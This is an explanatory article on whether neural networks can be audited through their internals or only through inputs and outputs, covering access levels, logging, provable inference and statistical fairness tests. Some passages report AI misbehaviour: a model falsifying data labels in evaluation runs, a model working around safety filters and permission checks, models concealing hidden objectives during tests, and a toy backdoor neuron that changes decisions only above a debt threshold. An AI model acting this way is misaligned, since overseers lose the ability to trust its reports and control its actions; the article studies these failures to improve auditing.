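# Can deep learning models be audited at the level of components, or only at the level of inputs and outputs?

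## What an audit checks, and what there is to look at inside a neural network

Deep learning builds artificial intelligence systems out of neural networks, which are large arrays of simple calculations whose settings come from data rather than from a programmer. Organisations use these systems to screen job applicants, score loans and sort patients, and governments have begun to require audits of them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before their first use and every year afterwards. The European Union's AI Act provides for "conformity assessments" before high-risk systems reach the market. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list both among a growing set of such rules.

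An auditor can feed a model inputs, record the outputs and compare them with the outputs it should have produced. An auditor can also open the network, divide it into parts and examine what each part does. Researchers disagree about whether deep learning models can be usefully divided into parts, and about whether an audit requires this.

### What a neural network computes

A neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In many networks, it passes on zero if the total is negative. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the results of one layer are the inputs of the next.

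Three neurons are enough to show the whole procedure. Imagine a lender whose network has two inputs, an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The first layer has two neurons and the second has one:

- Neuron A = (2 × income) − (1 × debt), or zero if that is negative
- Neuron B = (2 × debt) − (1 × income), or zero if that is negative
- Output = (1 × A) − (3 × B)

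The lender approves the loan if the output is above zero. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 2, neuron A comes to 4 and neuron B to 1, so the output is 4 − 3 = 1 and the lender approves. For an applicant with the same income and a debt of 3, both neurons come to 3, so the output is 3 − 9 = −6 and the lender refuses.

The six multipliers are the network's weights, or parameters, and they stay the same for every applicant. The values 4 and 1 are activations, which exist only while the network processes that one case. Someone with access to the inside can also perform an ablation, which means switching a component off to see what changes. Switching off neuron B raises the second applicant's output from −6 to 3, which turns the refusal into an approval. For an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, neuron B's activation is already zero, so switching it off changes nothing.

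Developers start with random values for the six weights, run the network on past cases, and after each case adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the output closer to the right answer. Suppose the first applicant later defaulted, so the output should have been lower. Adding one unit to the weight on neuron A raises the output by 4, and adding one unit to the weight on neuron B raises it by 1. These rates are called gradients. Lowering each weight by a tenth of its gradient takes the weight on A from 1 to 0.6 and the weight on B from −3 to −3.1. The same applicant now scores 2.4 − 3.1 = −0.7, which is a refusal. Real training adjusts the first layer in the same pass. Large language models are trained by the same kind of process, but with billions of weights. Their inputs are fragments of text coded as numbers, and their outputs are scores for every possible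 next fragment.

A single neuron that computes (5 × income) − (7 × debt) would give every applicant the same decision as the toy network. An auditor who saw only approvals and refusals could not tell which of the two the lender was using, and it would make no difference to the applicants. With only two inputs, a little algebra proves that the decisions match in every case. Nobody can do that for a language model, so the difference in how two models work begins to matter. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that when two models behave the same way, one may rely on patterns that hold up in new situations and the other on a brittle shortcut.

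### Parts that nobody specified

A mechanic can remove an aircraft's fuel pump, test it on a bench against the flow specified in its drawing, and send it back to its maker if it fails. Hand-written software can often be checked in a similar way. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a program for computing taxes, in which one module works out income, another works out deductions, and a third prints the return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies in the income module, and repairing that module cannot make the program less correct.

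They compare this with a system that writes captions for photographs. It has three learned components: a detector that lists objects, a language model that drafts 500 sentences from the list, and a ranker that picks one. For one photograph it produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the picture contained no blender. The detector had listed a blender with low confidence, the language model had drafted an implausible sentence around it, and the ranker had picked that sentence despite the low confidence. Kästner and colleagues see no clear way to say which component was at fault. In another case, researchers corrected the detector's list by hand and the caption got worse, changing from a teddy bear on a computer to a person in glasses holding a teddy bear on a keyboard.

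Kästner and colleagues attribute the problem to missing specifications. Developers use machine learning for captions because they cannot write down what makes a caption correct. Kästner and colleagues admit that ordinary software differs only in degree, since most programmers work from thin or informal specifications and separately tested plugins can clash. But a programmer can in principle supply the specification when asked.

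The caption system was also an easy case because engineers had chosen its three components and given each a job. Inside a single network, training determines what each part does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that developers design the rules of training, not the behaviours that emerge from it. Most neurons in an ordinary network seem to do many different things. This makes neurons hard to describe, though they are easy to find, so researchers have looked for other units, such as patterns in the activations (features) or pieces of the weight matrices.

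### What makes a check an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the applicable standards, or both. A widely used definition, quoted in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of forensic DNA software, adds that the assessment must be independent and must aim at accountability. An audit therefore checks a stated claim against a standard, and the auditor can question the answer. An auditor cannot test the claim "Our loan model is fair" until someone adds a measure of fairness, such as whether men and women with the same income and debt get the same decision.

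Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes accountability as a relationship in which a forum can request information from an agent about what it did, discuss it with the agent, and impose a sanction. Kun gives the example of Magna Carta, under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a grievance to the king and the whole body could enforce redress. With AI, the forum questions a responsible party such as the developer. None of this requires anyone to understand the network. For this reason, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish auditability from explainability and argue that a system can be independently assessed even if its workings are not intelligible.

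It helps to ask separately whether something is wrong, why it is wrong, and who is responsible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes an imagined incident that raises all three questions. A financial firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. Transcripts and account records can establish that something went wrong, but they may not show why. The same behaviour could result from poisoned training data, a corrupted entry in the firm's document store, a malicious instruction hidden in a text, an update to the model, or a weak check on the payment tool. Finding the cause does not settle who is responsible. If the fault lay in the provider's training data, the firm might still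 owe its clients compensation, depending on contracts and law.

People who want an audit differ in whether they care about a model's behavior or the mechanism behind it. A regulator may have grounds to act once tests show that a lender treats equally qualified men and women differently, whatever the mechanism. A rejected applicant usually wants to know why.

### Levels of access

What an auditor can find out depends on the access the developer grants. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI and added "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents and data about a system's development and deployment.

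| Access | What the auditor gets | In the loan example | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing else | Income 3, debt 2, "approve" | Test sets; attacks by hand or by automated trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | The score of 1 behind the approval, or the activations 4 and 1 | Attacks guided by the model's output probabilities |
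| White-box | Reads and alters weights, activations and gradients | All six weights, and the freedom to switch off neuron B | Attacks guided by gradients; study of internal mechanisms; further training to bring out dormant abilities |
| Documents and data | Training data, code, methods, results of internal tests | The past loans in the training data, and the lender's reasons for choosing them | Review of data and methods; better-aimed tests |

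Access to documents and data is separate from access to the model itself. An auditor may have all of a network's weights but know nothing about the data behind it, or have the complete training records but be unable to query the model. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on the developer's own machines but cannot copy the weights, which gives nearly all the benefits of white-box access with less risk of theft.

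Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" to describe the access of a firm that rents a model and holds its logs, prompts and tool records but cannot see any of the model's internals. In the incident they discuss, the deploying firm has grey-box access, the provider has white-box access, and the outside regulator starts with only inputs and outputs. The regulator therefore has the weakest evidence, even though it has the power to judge.

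Besides access to the model, an auditor needs information about it and time to do the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count these three as separate dimensions in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

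### When a component could be governed

White-box access lets an auditor find components, but a component that is interesting to a researcher may be useless to a regulator. Before anyone could attach a rule to it, the component would have to meet four conditions:

1. An auditor can locate it.
2. It has a stable, known function.
3. Changing it has a predictable effect.
4. Some person or organisation can take responsibility for it.

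A component that meets all four conditions is a governable unit. Neuron B in the loan network comes close. Its location is known, and it is active whenever debt exceeds half of income. Switching it off would turn refusals into approvals for applicants whose debt is between five-sevenths of their income and twice their income, and would change no other decision. Someone has to check these facts again if the lender retrains the network. The lender also has to appoint an owner for the neuron, because inspecting the weights can't show who is responsible for it.

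The effect of changing a component can be hard to determine even when engineers built the component on purpose. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied film and shopping recommenders in which up to nine separate retrieval routes propose items and a later stage ranks them. Their method registers an owner and a permitted change for every control under audit. In one case, *Mary Poppins* failed to reach a user's top ten. Switching off a route that had never proposed the film made no difference. But when three other routes were already off, switching off that route lifted the film to sixth place, because the route had been supporting the film's competitors. Across 258,809 such cases, switching off one control at a time found at most 7.45 per cent of the responsible controls that a fuller search identified. Li and colleagues note that causal responsibility is not moral or legal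 blame.

Ownership is also complicated when a bank rents its model from a provider. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that accountability assumes whoever explains a system also decides when and how it changes. The bank does not make those decisions. Even a component that met every condition would be only one part of the system, and Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a component in isolation as if that were enough to assess the whole system and the organisation around it.

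### The two positions

Some researchers think rigorous audits have to examine a model's internals. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access keeps auditors from studying components separately and produces unreliable explanations. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a narrower argument in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They accept that outside testing is sufficient for claims about bias or about whether a capability is present, but argue that it cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout the tests produces the same results as a model without one. They also concede that the study of network internals is not yet mature enough to close this gap alone. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) is more ambitious. It proposes inspecting circuits, the subsets of a network that carry out particular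 behaviours, to provide evidence for audits, certification and insurance.

On the other side, Cen and Alur say that every auditor should have at least black-box access and that full access is often unnecessary. Evidence from queries clearly comes from the system under audit, and the same test works on systems with quite different designs. They acknowledge that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more information. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms commercially, had already replied to Casper and colleagues in *Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024).

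In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further and class neural networks with the weather and the brain, as complex systems whose behaviour does not reduce to mechanisms small enough for a person to grasp. They object to the search for parts and recommend studying networks from the top down, by reading and adjusting patterns of activity spread across many neurons. An auditor would need white-box access to use this method.

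## What a log of inputs and outputs can prove

An input-output log records what a system received, which version ran, with what settings, and what it returned. Anyone who deploys a model can keep one without seeing inside the network. Its value in a later dispute depends on details that are easy to store at the time but impossible to recover afterwards.

Suppose the lender in the loan example replaces its three neurons with a language model. A search program, called a retriever, fetches pages from the lender's policy handbook. The model processes these pages and the loan application, then writes a recommendation, which a loan officer accepts or overrides.

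### One record, field by field

| Field | Example | Question it answers later | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | The application, the lender's standing instructions, two retrieved handbook pages | What did the model process? | Nobody can rerun the case, or tell a faulty model from a faulty document |
| Model version and hash of the weights | "Loan reader 4.2" and a 64-character fingerprint | Which network produced this? | An updated model can pass for the original |
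| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 8121, limit of 400 text fragments | Could chance have changed the answer? | A rerun may differ for reasons nobody can trace |
| Output | "Refuse. Debt exceeds the policy limit." | What did the system recommend? | Nobody can compare the recommendation with the letter the applicant got |
| Human override | None; officer 17 accepted | Did a person change the result? | The lender can blame the officer, and the officer the system |
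| Time | 3 March 2026, 14:02 | Which rules and software were in force? | Nobody can match the case to an update or an outage |

The input field has to hold everything that reached the model, which is often more than the user typed. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes systems that automatically add a user's stored preferences to each request, after which developer instructions or platform rules can alter the result again. The field also has to hold the text of any retrieved pages. In the imagined fraud at a financial firm described earlier, one possible cause was a corrupted entry in the firm's document store. A log could confirm or exclude that cause if it held a copy of the retrieved text, but not if it held only the page's address, because someone may have corrected the page since.

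The version field needs a hash because a product name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. But a hash of the weights doesn't cover every change. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without changing the product name, including shortening the text the model receives, skipping some of its layers, and returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

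Sampling settings matter because the software around a language model turns its scores for the next fragment of text, or token, into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature sets how often it draws a lower-scoring token, and the seed is the number that initializes the random draw. The settings should also include the rule for when to stop. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving which model produced a text, includes the stopping rule in its proof, because otherwise every shortened version of a valid answer would also count as valid. A server could then shorten "Refuse, unless the applicant has a guarantor" to "Refuse".

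### Why the same input can give a different output

With the seed on record, an auditor can repeat the random draw. The lender could also avoid the random draw by always taking the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). Neither step guarantees that the same input will produce the same text. *DiFR* (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent one input to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, using the same software and greedy decoding, and got 80 different outputs.

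The differences come from rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but add up thousands of products at a time, and the order of addition can vary from run to run. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the two texts can differ too.

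This means that the other customers on the server at 14:02 may have affected the applicant's answer through the amount of work they sent, but *LLM-42* (2026) finds that the content of their requests has no influence. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that outputs can also differ between types of graphics chip and between different numbers of chips, even with identical weights, prompts and software.

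Engineers can make outputs repeatable in several ways. LMSYS uses replacement routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard routines but holds the shape of the batch constant, so that a protected request gives the same output every time, down to the last bit. *LLM-42* argues for enforcing exact repeatability only where someone needs it, as in safety audits, since most requests gain nothing from it. A lender can't know in advance which refusals applicants will contest, so it would have to make all of them repeatable.

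For many audits a near match is enough. *DiFR* fixes the seed and checks whether the tokens agree closely with a trusted rerun. It can detect a provider that has secretly compressed the weights to four bits each with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. (AUROC is a score for how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.)

### Keeping the weights keeps the inside open

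Nobody has to store activations, because they can be recomputed from the input and the weights. If the lender's old log shows an income of 3 and a debt of 2, anyone with the six weights can work out that neuron A had an activation of 4 and neuron B had an activation of 1. They can also work out what the model would have output with neuron B switched off.

The same holds for a language model. The random draw causes no difficulty because the log already contains the output, so the auditor can feed the recorded input and answer through the network together. Each position in the text depends only on what came before it, so a single pass over the finished text gives the same scores as producing it token by token. *Sable* relies on this in its proofs. On ordinary hardware, the auditor would recover the original activations apart from small rounding differences.

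A lender that keeps the exact inputs and weights therefore allows auditors to examine the network internally by any method, including those invented after the loan decision. If someone deletes the weights, auditors have only the log. It would still show an income of 3, a debt of 2 and an approval, but the single neuron that computes (5 × income) − (7 × debt) would have produced the same entry, so they could not tell which network the lender had used.

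Keeping the weights is harder when the lender rents its model, because the provider holds them and the lender has only the log. A contract would have to require the provider to keep each version used to make decisions, along with the software that ran it. An auditor could then use the hash in the log to check that the provider has supplied the right file.

### Making a log hard to falsify

A lender under investigation has a motive to edit its records. A hash chain makes edits detectable. Each new record includes the hash of the record before it, so a change to record 500 alters that record's hash, which then no longer matches the copy in record 501. The lender could hide the change by recomputing every record from 500 onwards. But if it had been sending its latest hash to a regulator every evening, the recomputed hashes would not match the regulator's copies.

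The chain protects only what the lender entered, so the lender can still record a false input or leave a case out. Giving each applicant the hash of their own record would expose some omissions, but a false record would still carry a valid hash. Song makes a similar objection to receipts that a provider signs for its own answers, because the signature comes from the party under suspicion.

A provider can also publish a hash of its weights in advance, a simple form of commitment that fixes the weights without revealing them. A regulator could rerun a case to confirm that the committed weights produced a particular answer, but Song points out that a rerun requires the weights, the full text and the seed. Customers of a closed model do not have them.

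Cryptographers have been working on proofs for people in that position. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove that a committed model produced a given response. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets a checker verify the result of a calculation without seeing the secret numbers in it. Anthropic tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

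To use FlashProve, the provider first commits to the model's weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one chip.

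This is a large advance, but it doesn't yet suit the lender. Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing it. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, which a loan application with two handbook pages could easily exceed. Pogorelec adds that the team does not promise that the system's paper, its protocol in the proof-checking language Lean and its running code all agree.

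Proving would be less of a burden if the provider proved only contested decisions, which it could do afterwards from the log and the preserved weights. But Song objects that FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial servers use rounded decimals. The two versions can give different answers on long texts or when two tokens have nearly equal scores, so an honest provider might be unable to prove its own answer.

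Song's alternative checks random samples of the calculation the server actually performed, and accepts small rounding differences. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that tolerance from half to a tenth raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, the proof would be weak evidence about a loan recommendation, because a single word can determine the decision. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also opens random samples of a committed calculation. It cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee.

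Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes another approach, in which servers use special hardware to prove they are trustworthy before they receive readable data. Song replies that this requires trusting the chip maker's keys and firmware instead.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that proving a standardised rerun after the event is no evidence that the original run took place. A proof can show that a set of weights produces a given output from a given input, but not that the lender entered the applicant's real income or asked the model only once. *Sable* limits repeated attempts by computing the seed from the weights, the prompt, the settings and a random number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't keep trying seeds until it gets an answer it likes.

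### Logging between the modules

Most deployed systems contain several programs around the network. The lender's system has a retriever, the model and perhaps a filter that blocks forbidden wording. Engineers built these modules separately, so they can record what passes from one to the next even if nobody can divide the network itself into parts. If the retriever fetched an outdated handbook page, an auditor can see that in the record of what it passed to the model, without examining the model's internals.

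FunnelAudit, a method that Li and colleagues tested on film and shopping recommenders, shows how much such records can prove. After reviewers register the disputed event and the modules in question, it reruns every later stage under every combination of the permitted changes. Nine routes give 512 combinations, and adding the rule that sets how many items each route may contribute doubles that to 1,024. For each module, FunnelAudit looks for the smallest set of other changes after which switching that module would alter the outcome.

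Li and colleagues could rule modules out as the cause of an outcome as well as identify them as the cause. In 89.80 to 97.56 per cent of cases where an item had missed a user's top ten, depending on the data and the system, no permitted combination would have brought it in. The cause in those cases must have been outside the registered modules, for instance in the final ranking model. A separately written program reproduced all 9,121,792 outcomes they checked.

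They also found that a log has to record which rule combined the routes' results. Among the three rules they compared, switching from one to another changed whether an item appeared in the list in only 0.31 to 2.39 per cent of cases. But when an item was left out under both rules, an average of 21 to 54 per cent of the routes named as responsible under either rule were named under only one. An auditor who reran the case with the wrong rule would usually get the right list but could still hold the wrong team responsible.

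The experiment had favourable conditions. Every module gave the same result each time and had only two settings, and Li and colleagues had rebuilt the whole system from public data. The number of combinations of settings doubles with each added module, so a system with thirty modules would require more than a billion reruns for a single request.

Neumann and Singh doubt that modules stay separate enough for this kind of audit. They borrow an image from earlier work, comparing some AI supply chains to a salad, from which a cook can remove an ingredient, and many others to a blended soup. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot, and a database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another company's service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, a language model writes a crisis response, and the employer receives a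 formal report. Each module may have worked as designed. The modules may belong to different organisations, each of which usually sees only its own part.

The objection weakens the idea that a boundary log will identify one faulty module, but the log is still useful because a record of each handover would show where a passing complaint turned into a crisis. Neumann and Singh themselves want audits to examine modules both individually and together. FunnelAudit does this for a fixed set of modules run by one organization. It is harder to do when an AI agent chooses its tools during the task, because the list of modules can differ with every request.

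The audit also depends on what the modules' owners write in their logs. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, planted a fault at one step and asked another model to find it. Each agent had filed a report, which could include a guess about where the fault began. In 59.5 per cent of the runs with agents based on GPT-4.1 mini, no agent named the true origin. In those runs, the auditing model found the origin 4.1 per cent of the time from the reports and 60.3 per cent from the raw documents. Random guessing would have scored 20 per cent.

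Deleting only the agents' guesses from the reports raised the 4.1 per cent to 45.2 per cent. But when an agent had guessed correctly, the same deletion lowered the auditor's score from 70.5 to 55.7 per cent. A practical solution is to store what each module received and returned in one field and its verdict in another, so that an auditor can examine the evidence before seeing the verdict.

### Logging duties in the AI Act

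The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires much less than the record described above. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use, but the article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input behind each match and the people who verified the result.

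Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not yet apply to the lender.

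None of the three articles requires anyone to keep the model's weights, so a provider could keep complete logs and still delete the model. A lender could also delete its logs after six months, unless another law set a longer period, and anyone who complained later would have to do without them. ISO/IEC 24970, a project on AI system logging by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, could supply the list of fields that Article 12 leaves open.

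### Causes, and cases that never arrived

A log records what happened, but showing what caused it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The recommender's log showed that *Mary Poppins* was missing from a user's top ten. To find out which routes had kept it out, Li and colleagues had to change the system and run it again. Storing a model's written reasoning does not remove the need for such experiments, because that text is another output and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

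A log also doesn't show how a system would respond to inputs that nobody sent. Suppose that for a year every applicant to the lender's original three-neuron network had debts below half of their income. Neuron B would have stayed at zero, and the network would have approved them all. Even thousands of accurate records would be identical whether the weight on neuron B was −3, which leads to refusals at higher debts, or +3, which would approve everyone. An auditor has to submit an application with higher debts to find out how the network treats it.

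## Testing a model from the outside

A single test shows how the model handles one case. Most claims that auditors check, such as "the lender treats men and women alike" or "the assistant never reveals a password", cover far more cases than anyone can submit. The auditor therefore has to choose a sample and work out how far the results apply beyond it.

### A statistical audit, step by step

Suppose a regulator suspects that the lender turns down women too often. The harm is a refused loan, and the groups are men and women. The auditor then needs a measure to compare how the lender treats the two groups.

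The simplest measure is the difference between the two approval rates. American employment regulators divide one rate by the other and treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this threshold to a standard classifier's predictions on Adult, a public set of US census records. Women received the favourable prediction at 0.078 times the rate for men, and the ratio for race was 0.386.

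Other measures compare error rates between groups. Suppose the lender's model puts each applicant in a low-risk band, where 10 per cent default, or a high-risk band, where 60 per cent default, and these rates hold for both sexes. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band, which contains 200 of 1,000 men and 600 of 1,000 women. Of the 800 men who would have repaid, it refuses 80, or 10 per cent. Of the 600 women who would have repaid, it refuses 240, or 40 per cent. The bands are equally accurate for both sexes, but the lender refuses reliable women at four times the rate of reliable men.

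When two groups default at different rates, a model that makes mistakes generally cannot meet both standards. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, found the same conflict in artificial patient data, where the correction that made risk scores more accurate did not reliably equalise errors. An auditor should therefore commit to a measure before seeing any results. Otherwise someone can pick whichever measure the lender passes.

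The next step is to collect cases. Real decisions show what happened to actual applicants, but the men and women who applied may differ in income and debt. An auditor can avoid this problem by submitting two constructed applications that differ only in the applicant's first name. Constructed cases can still mislead, however. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, and its *Humanless Resources?* reports that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. An auditor who submits each CV only once could mistake this random variation for discrimination.

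Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 men and 1,000 women at random from the lender's records and finds that it approved 60 per cent of the men and 52 per cent of the women. The estimated gap is 8 percentage points. Another 2,000 applicants would have given a slightly different figure, so the auditor also calculates how much the gap tends to vary between samples:

- Variation from the men: 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00024
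- Variation from the women: 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00025
- Square root of the sum: about 0.022, or 2.2 points (the standard error)
- Margin: 1.96 × 2.2 = about 4.3 points

The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 3.7 to 12.3 points. If auditors drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

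With only 100 people in each group, the same approval rates would give an interval from about −5.7 to 21.7 points, and the auditor would report no significant difference. *KAISEN* warns that this result can mean either that there is no disparity or that the smallest group is too small to reveal one. Auditors who find no significant difference should therefore state how large a gap they could have missed.

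The verdict here also depends on the measure. Dividing 52 by 60 gives 0.87, so the lender passes the four-fifths test despite a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. Neither result shows why the gap exists. If the women had lower incomes on average, the auditor could compare men and women with the same income and debt. It is a legal question whether the lender should have to answer for the whole gap or only for the part that remains after that comparison.

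Auditors can repeat the calculation for smaller groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) did this for COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Using a threshold of one percentage point, the paper flagged Black men under 25 for a higher rate of positive predictions than white defendants. But testing more groups raises the chance of a false alarm. With twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent, so audits of many groups need stricter thresholds.

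### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, is the largest study of this kind. It covers 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers in 11 sectors. One vendor's algorithms assessed every application. The study examined each position separately, following the standards of American employment law, and found that 25.87 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 14.74 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the selection rates disadvantaged their group. These percentages describe where people applied, not how many lost a job through bias.

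Ryan General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, identifies the vendor as pymetrics, now owned by Harver. He also gives a more direct measure of the harm, reporting that about 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if, for each position, they had been selected at the same rate as the most-selected racial group.

Earlier studies of the same vendor had found little disparity because they pooled the positions. Suppose 80 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Asian applicants pass the screening for a warehouse job, while 40 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Asian applicants pass for an office job. Both jobs fail the four-fifths test, in opposite directions. When the two jobs are pooled, 120 of 200 applicants in each group pass, so the disparity disappears.

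Bommasani and colleagues also found that more people were rejected by every employer they applied to than would have been if the decisions had been independent. An auditor with only one employer's records could not have discovered this, even with full access to the algorithm. The study used data from many employers, and the researchers describe themselves as the only independent group to have studied deployed hiring algorithms on this scale.

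### Failures too rare to appear

Testing a few thousand cases is enough to reveal an eight-point gap. But some failures matter even if they happen once in ten thousand uses, such as an assistant sending a client's savings to a stranger. An auditor may run thousands of tests for such a failure without seeing one.

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A system that fails in a fraction p of cases has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Srivastava (2026) derives the same relation in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, showing that an auditor needs about 3,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

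| Tests, all clean | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 150 |
| 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 | 55 |

The two largest test counts in the table come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of its model Astra. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and saw no behaviour at its highest severity level, which it reserves for harmful acts that form part of a broader plan. The evaluator Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task 20,000 times, with prompts that explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra never falsified a label.

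In the baseline version of Apollo's task, however, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The 20,000 clean runs used prompts that spelled out the harm, so the bound they support holds for those prompts but not for the baseline ones. A small test can also easily miss a real problem. An evaluator who had stopped after 100 baseline runs would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsified labels.

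The bound also holds only if somebody notices every failure. OpenAI used another model to judge the severity of what Astra did. If that model had caught only half of the most severe cases, the bound would double to about 1 in 9,000. The tests also have to be independent, because 3,000 slightly reworded versions of one loan application provide much less evidence than 3,000 different applications.

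Monitoring real use can provide a larger sample. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring inside the company caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. At that rate, an auditor running 3,000 tests would have had at least a 74 per cent chance of finding no cases. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which may be too late if the failure is serious.

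Even a very large sample may leave out conditions that a particular user will meet. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows. Even if the car very rarely failed in the test drives, it could fail often for that driver.

### Two networks with the same test results

Suppose someone adds a third neuron to the first layer of the original loan network:

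- Neuron C = (1 × debt) − 12, or zero if that is negative

The output now includes an extra 100 × C. For anyone with a debt of $120,000 or less, neuron C is zero and the output is unchanged. An applicant with an income of $100,000 and a debt of $130,000 used to score −41 and be refused. The altered network gives the same applicant a score of 59 and approves the application.

If none of the auditor's test applications has a debt above $120,000, the two networks return the same number every time, and no statistical method can tell them apart. The auditor could find the change by testing higher debts, but would need a reason to try them. In a network this small, someone with access to the weights would see neuron C immediately. Srivastava and others have proved, under common cryptographic assumptions, that a model can contain harmful behaviour that no feasible amount of outside testing would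 find.

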